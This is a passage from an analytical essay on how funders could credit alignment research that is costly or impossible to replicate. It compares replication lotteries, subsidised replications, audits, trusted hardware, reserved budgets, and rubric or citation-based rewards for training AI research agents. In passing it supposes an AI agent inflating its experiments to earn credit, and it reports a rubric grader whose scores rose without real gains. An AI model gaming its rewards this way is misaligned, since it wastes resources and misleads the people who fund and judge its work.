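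For each of their ten failures, they chose a model that still had plenty of room to improve on the relevant benchmarks, so every failure was one that a small model already showed. That was sensible for testing whether agents can fix known problems, but their success rate of ten out of ten doesn't apply to failures that small models don't show.

A small experiment is a reasonable first test for familiar failures such as flattery, particularly if researchers use several benchmarks and check the result on a somewhat larger model. But success on a small model gives little reassurance about scheming or about misbehaviour during long projects.

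### Whether automation frees people for vaguer problems

Wen and colleagues offer another reason not to worry about agents concentrating on well-specified problems. Alignment has more promising directions than researchers, so if agents take over the problems with a clear score, people can spend more time on vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. The price difference makes this plausible. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting its graphics processors, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

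They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no clear score, since people could then train models to do work they can't fully judge themselves. This too depends on whether the results transfer, because the solution would have to work on models far more capable than the ones in the study.

The argument about freed time is persuasive for a company that pays its researchers a salary and tells them what to work on, but it is weaker for researchers who depend on credit for confirmed claims. Agents might produce so many small results that researchers get less credit for each one, but under the strict rule researchers would still get no credit for a threat model or a safety argument. Some researchers would probably respond by supervising more agents on small problems.

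Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without overfitting. This work is partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what a deception benchmark should count as deception, and rerunning the benchmark can't settle that.

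## Ways to credit claims that are expensive or impossible to replicate

A funder could keep replication-dependent credit for cheap experiments and pay for other work differently. It could change a term in the formula for expected credit, such as the probability that someone attempts a replication or the credit per claim. It could also pay for unreplicated work on the basis of a weaker check or somebody's judgement.

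The case for crediting claims that are expensive or impossible to replicate depends partly on what published research is for. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes two deliberately exaggerated attitudes. People with the "Book of Truths" attitude want every published claim to be reliable enough for outsiders to act on, and would spare no expense on replication. Those with the "Book of Conversations" attitude treat papers as an exchange of ideas among specialists, who expect some claims to be wrong. The first attitude suits a vaccine trial, where a false result could harm many people, and the second suits the early exploration of an effect.

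Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A developer choosing a safeguard needs reliable claims, while someone proposing a new threat model is starting a discussion. The strict rule requires both kinds of work to be reliable.

### Paying more for valuable or expensive claims

The simplest change is to raise the credit for some claims. Suppose a funder gave credit in proportion to computing time, so that the 1,000-hour run in the invented example earned 100 times as much as a 10-hour project. The run's expected credit would rise from 0.036 units to 3.6. Spending the same budget on small projects would still earn far more, 53.2 units, because the increase makes up for the run's size but not for how rarely anyone tries to replicate it.

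Giving credit in proportion to cost also rewards waste. If two teams establish the same claim, one with 500 GPU-hours and the other with 1,000, the less efficient team gets twice the credit. An AI agent that controls its own computing budget could easily make its experiments larger than necessary.

Crediting claims by their value avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate the value. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can't always predict a project's impact, and that not every benefit has an economic equivalent.

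With a bounty, whoever wants the answer decides how much credit to offer for it. In Dogah's plan for a publishing platform, an agent or institution posts a research question and stakes some of its own reputation on it. An agent whose paper answers the question and passes review receives the stake. If several agents succeed, they share it in proportion to their papers' scores. If nobody succeeds before the deadline, the poster gets the stake back.

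Stakes reflect what an answer is worth to the person posting the question, but research on AI risks also benefits many people who would never post a bounty. A company may also not want to pay for evidence that its product is unsafe. Dogah's bounties require a formally specified hypothesis, so nobody could post one for a danger nobody has thought of yet.

### Choosing claims for replication by lottery

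A funder could randomly select claims for replication, with a known probability for each, instead of waiting for other teams to choose them. It would then divide the payment for each claim by that probability, so a claim with a one-in-twenty chance of selection would earn twenty times the usual credit if it was selected and replicated.

The method comes from decision markets, in which people bet on the results of several possible actions and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one. Nobody can settle bets on the actions not chosen, which gives traders a reason to bet dishonestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that this incentive disappears if every action has some chance of being chosen and the organiser divides the payout on the chosen action by that action's chance. Traders then expect to earn as much as they would if the organiser could settle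 every bet.

For research credit, let p be the probability of selection, s the chance that the claim replicates and V its normal credit:

expected credit = p × s × (V ÷ p) = s × V

The probability of selection cancels out. With the probabilities from the invented example and one unit of normal credit per claim, the lottery gives these results before any discount for delay.

| | Small project | Large run |
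|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Payment if the claim replicates | 1.25 | 20 |
| Expected credit | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of credit | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Average computing time spent on replication, per claim | 8 GPU-hours | 50 GPU-hours |

Under the lottery, the large run earns more credit per claim than a small project, but the same budget pays for 100 small projects. After the discount for delay, those projects earn 66.5 units and the large run earns 0.72, a ratio of about 92 to 1. The ratio was 1,480 to 1 under the strict rule and 100 to 1 when credit came on publication. The lottery removes the bias that the strict rule adds, but not the advantage of producing many claims. Combining the lottery with credit based on computing time would raise the large run to 72 units and make the two options roughly equal, but it would again reward waste.

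The lottery also adds little computing time, since testing one large run in twenty takes, on average, 5 per cent of the time used by the original runs. But the funder has to set the probabilities itself and pay only for tests that the lottery selects. If a researcher could raise the chance of a test from 5 to 50 per cent by persuading a friendly laboratory to run one, the large run's expected credit would rise from 0.9 to 9 units.

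Risk is a bigger problem, because a team with one large run is as likely to earn nothing under the lottery as under the strict rule. If 20 such teams shared their credit equally, each would still expect 0.9 units, but the standard deviation would fall from 4.1 to about 0.9. But sharing would weaken each team's incentive to do careful work, since the team would keep only a twentieth of the credit it earned. The lottery also wouldn't help an AI agent in training, which would still receive rewards for large runs too rarely to learn much from them.

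Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried this kind of payment with real money in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024). They gave 162 social scientists tokens worth $50 each to bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The team promised to replicate the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. A correct share paid one token for the 24 experiments chosen by price and 8.5 tokens for the two chosen at random, because each of the 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of selection.

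Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The trial shows that people can run and use a payment scheme of this kind. But it paid forecasters instead of the original authors, and all the experiments were cheap online studies, so it provides no evidence that researchers would take on expensive projects for a small chance of a large reward.

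Small probabilities also make rewards highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) note in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. A funder with 20 large runs in the lottery would expect to pay 18 units, but would owe 60 if three of them were selected and replicated.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying forecasters for predicting a proxy instead, such as separate evidence that the organiser already holds. The organiser can then pay them without waiting for any outcome. A funder could collect honest opinions this way about a claim that nobody can test. But the method assumes that each person's evidence is independent, and forecasters who all make the same mistake as the funder would still earn full payment.

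The lottery can't credit a claim that has no chance of a replication attempt, because the payment is divided by that chance. Holzmeister and colleagues had to exclude three of the 44 articles they first identified, because the studies used software or platforms that no longer existed or methods the team didn't know. Replicators would also have to exclude a study of a withdrawn or private model.

### Paying for costly replications

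A funder can also make replication attempts more likely by paying for them directly. Researchers may not do many otherwise. Smaldino and McElreath simulated laboratories whose replication rate could evolve, with a published replication worth half as much as a new finding, and the rate rose only to about 8 per cent. Stewart and Plotkin found that when an outside agency replicated a fixed share of studies, a field could start from lower standards and still move towards careful work.

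The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much replication is worth funding in medicine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested spending at least 20 per cent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget on replication, or almost $10 billion a year. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) concludes that about 1.4 per cent, or $675 million, could be well spent.

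IFP compares the cost of a replication with the research money it would save by steering scientists away from a false result. It assumes a failed replication eventually cuts a paper's citations by about 35 per cent, and that only a small share of citations reflect real influence on later work. A return of 1 means a dollar spent on replication does as much good as a dollar spent on new research.

The table gives IFP's results for a paper published three years ago. IFP assumes that a replication costs $75,000, a quarter of the cost of an original paper. Repeating a large training run can cost as much as the original, so the last column shows IFP's returns divided by four.

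| Expected citations over 15 years | Chance that the paper is unreliable | Return at a quarter of the original cost | Return at the full original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 20% | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| 600 | 33% | 7.77 | 1.94 |

IFP estimates that about 7 per cent of NIH-funded papers would have a return above 1.5 if replicated. Replicating these roughly 9,000 papers a year at $75,000 each would cost $675 million. By the same reasoning, a fund for alignment research should repeat a large run only if the result is both influential and doubtful.

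But IFP counts only wasted research money. If a developer relies on a safeguard that doesn't work, the harm could be far greater than the money wasted on some misdirected papers. Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that expensive replications are worthwhile when the potential harm is serious or common enough. On that view, the claims that developers rely on deserve priority even if few researchers cite them.

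Subsidies can easily go to the wrong studies. IFP warns that researchers may apply to replicate whatever they were already planning to build on. An NIH scheme relies on researchers to nominate their own studies and pays at most $50,000. A cap of that size would exclude the $94,000 comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, just as the $500 limit at *Organic Syntheses* excludes expensive reactions.

Replications are also worth more when they happen sooner. In the middle row of IFP's figures, the return falls from 1.36 to 0.71 if the replication comes six years after publication instead of three. Traditional grants take 8 to 20 months from application to award, and a developer may have withdrawn the model by then. IFP recommends letting scientists vote on the studies they doubt or place bounties on them, and paying laboratories quickly to test those studies.

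Agents like the one that Falck and colleagues trained could reduce the labour involved. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which examines how reliably automated research systems judge ideas, proposes basing replication budgets on how much results vary across programs and random starts, and on what each run costs. It also found that, on some tasks, the program a system selected did better than new programs based on the same idea. Rerunning the selected program would miss this difference, so credit for an idea should depend on someone writing a new program.

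Subsidizing replications of half of all large runs would take 500 GPU-hours per original run, ten times as many as the lottery. It would test many more of the claims, but it wouldn't help when a developer refuses to give access to its model.

### Partial credit for cheaper checks

Some checks can expose errors in a large study without repeating it. Outsiders can reanalyse published results, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the Chinchilla data. They can also rerun short stretches of training if the team publishes its logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Suppose the 1,000-hour run has 100 equal stretches and the team faked 20 of them. Rerunning ten at random would take 100 GPU-hours and have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

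Suppose a funder gave half a unit of credit for passing such an audit. If auditors checked 80 per cent of large runs, 95 per cent of those passed, and the results came as quickly as for small projects, a large run's total expected credit would rise from 0.036 units to about 0.40. Small projects would still earn about 134 times as much as the large run, if they couldn't get audit credit too.

Special hardware could automate some of these checks. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran and what result came out. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) compares it with inspection by editors. If editors inspected one submission in five and caught half of the manipulated ones they inspected, a cheat would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught. With certificates, the chance would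 be close to 100 per cent, because a cheat would have to defeat the hardware. A company could perhaps use the same method to certify results from private data.

Audits and certificates deserve less credit than a replication because they leave the original team's choices unchanged, and so can't detect a lucky random start or a badly designed experiment. They also depend on researchers preparing their materials. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that only 25 to 30 per cent of authors at one database conference submitted their experiments for a reproducibility check, but that at another venue, where organisers asked only for code and data, more than 65 per cent of papers included them. In a separate study, less than half of the code ran even after the investigators contacted the authors.

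Credit could also come in stages. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a proposal by Lewandowsky and Oberauer under which journals would publish new findings as provisional. Findings that replicated would become permanent, with the replicators as co-authors, and journals would withdraw those that failed. In a milder version, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* gives a badge to articles that others have reproduced, and publishes reports of successful and failed attempts alongside the originals. With staged credit, an expensive study has some standing before anyone tries to replicate it, though that may never happen.

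In a registered report, reviewers assess a study's plan, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it turns out to be. This suits large training runs because they can point out flaws before anyone spends the computing time. Reviewers still have to judge whether the question is worth the cost, and researchers often depart from their plans.

Some conceptual work could earn partial credit through its predictions. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that once one prediction of a theory has succeeded, testing a different one often reveals more than repeating the first test. Someone who proposes a threat model could state in advance what it implies about the next generation of models, and get credit if the prediction comes true. But when a theory is vague, its predictions depend on extra assumptions, and registering those assumptions makes them explicit but no less arbitrary. Many threat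 models are vague, so a failed prediction might refute only an added assumption.

For one-off frontier studies, the most useful arrangement would be for developers to let outside teams test their systems. Davis-Stober and colleagues estimate that training the largest commercial models costs more than $100 million, so access is far cheaper than training a substitute. The developer would have to provide staff time and accept some risk that its secrets leak. If it also chose the team and the tests, the check would be less independent than a replication.

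### Reserving money for work judged without replication

Funders and universities could reserve some of their money and jobs for work that a panel judges on its merits. Even a conceptual argument with no testable predictions could then earn credit, because credit would depend on the panel's judgement instead of the probability that someone attempts a replication.

The panel will make mistakes. Suppose one submitted argument in ten is valuable, and the panel funds 60 per cent of the valuable ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Only 40 per cent of the funded arguments would be valuable. The money may still be well spent if one accurate threat model is worth several failures, but nobody can show that a threat model is worth that much by counting replications.

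Researchers would also have a reason to make their work look untestable. Someone with a weak experiment could withhold the code or describe the result as a conceptual contribution, then apply to the reserve. To discourage this, the funder could refuse any claim that outsiders could test for less than a set amount of money, and require applicants to publish whatever others would need to test their claims.

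Liu and colleagues propose a way to guard against bias in such judges. AI agents would first assess anonymous submissions against published criteria, and a paid human jury would then examine the evidence. The institution would change details such as the author's affiliation, the wording or the topic, and check whether the assessments changed when they shouldn't. Several agents based on the same model would not count as independent judges, and jurors would earn nothing for merely agreeing with the AI. Liu and colleagues did not simulate this scheme. It could detect a preference for famous laboratories, but not a mistaken belief about AI risk that the whole panel shares.

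The right size for the reserve is also a matter of judgement. If it is too small, theorists will leave or switch to small experiments. If it is too large, the field goes back to rewarding persuasive writing, which the replication rule was meant to prevent.

### Rewarding good plans and likely influence

Researchers have trained AI systems using marking schemes and citations as substitutes for experimental results. Both provide a reward quickly for any kind of research, so it no longer matters how much a replication would cost or how likely anyone is to attempt one. Both are proxies, though, so Hullman's demand that people state the assumptions behind a proxy applies to them too.

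In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a language model to write research plans without running any experiments. Another model extracted a research goal and a ten-item grading rubric from each of a set of published papers. A copy of the first model, from before this training, graded the plans and counted a rubric item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.

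Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70 per cent of comparisons. A later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that the experts also preferred the trained model's plan to one from Grok-4-Thinking, a larger model, for 59.6 per cent of goals. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but found them more feasible in only 36 per cent of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44 per cent.

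The grader seems to have caused part of this problem. As training continued, its marks for the plans' economy rose while a stronger model's marks fell. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores also kept rising without a matching rise in the stronger model's scores, so Goel and colleagues used an earlier version of the model being trained.

Unlike a replication rule, which favours experiments that are cheap to repeat, this reward favoured plans that were more complicated than necessary. Rubric scores could help a funder compare plans for large runs, but someone else should check the cost of each plan. Because the rubrics come from published papers, they may also undervalue approaches that have not yet been published.

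Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

The best trained model scored 82.7 per cent, up from 69.7 before training and slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6. It did best on mathematics (89.7 per cent) and scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. Training also raised scores by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers shared an author or covered similar topics, so the model had learned to do more than recognise famous names and popular subjects.

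Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of this kind to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three leading AI models picked its ideas over those of the untrained version for 81.5 per cent of papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result shows only that AI judges picked them.

Citations measure influence, which can come from a false result, as it did with some of the cancer studies that Amgen failed to confirm. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important work attracts few citations at first, and that their controls don't remove every bias. Their judge compared only papers from the same field, so their results don't show whether it can choose between a threat model and a fine-tuning experiment, as funders of alignment research have to. If agents earned credit for predicted citations, they would probably crowd into topics that are already popular.

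### Which remedies suit which research

The table compares how each remedy would work for the four kinds of alignment research.

| Remedy | Small experiment | Large training run | One-off frontier study | Conceptual argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More credit for value or cost | Rarely needed | Helps if someone attempts a replication, but may reward waste | No help without outside access | No help if credit still requires replication |
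| Lottery with scaled payment | Works, with little effect on incentives | Removes the bias the rule adds, but most teams earn nothing | Works only if the developer admits testers | Cannot apply |
| Subsidised replication | Cheap, but often unnecessary | Worthwhile for influential or safety-critical claims that are in doubt | Cannot buy access that the developer refuses | Nothing to repeat |
| Partial credit for other checks | Full replication is usually better | Good fit, though audits miss design flaws | Best option if the developer cooperates | Possible only for testable predictions |
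| Reserved budget | Should not qualify | Possible if a panel reviews the plan first | Possible, but the panel relies on the developer's account | Best option, limited by the panel's judgement |
| Rubric scores or predicted citations | Less reliable than replication | Can compare plans, but may favour needless complexity | Can compare plans, but not check private results | Can rank papers, but may favour popular topics |
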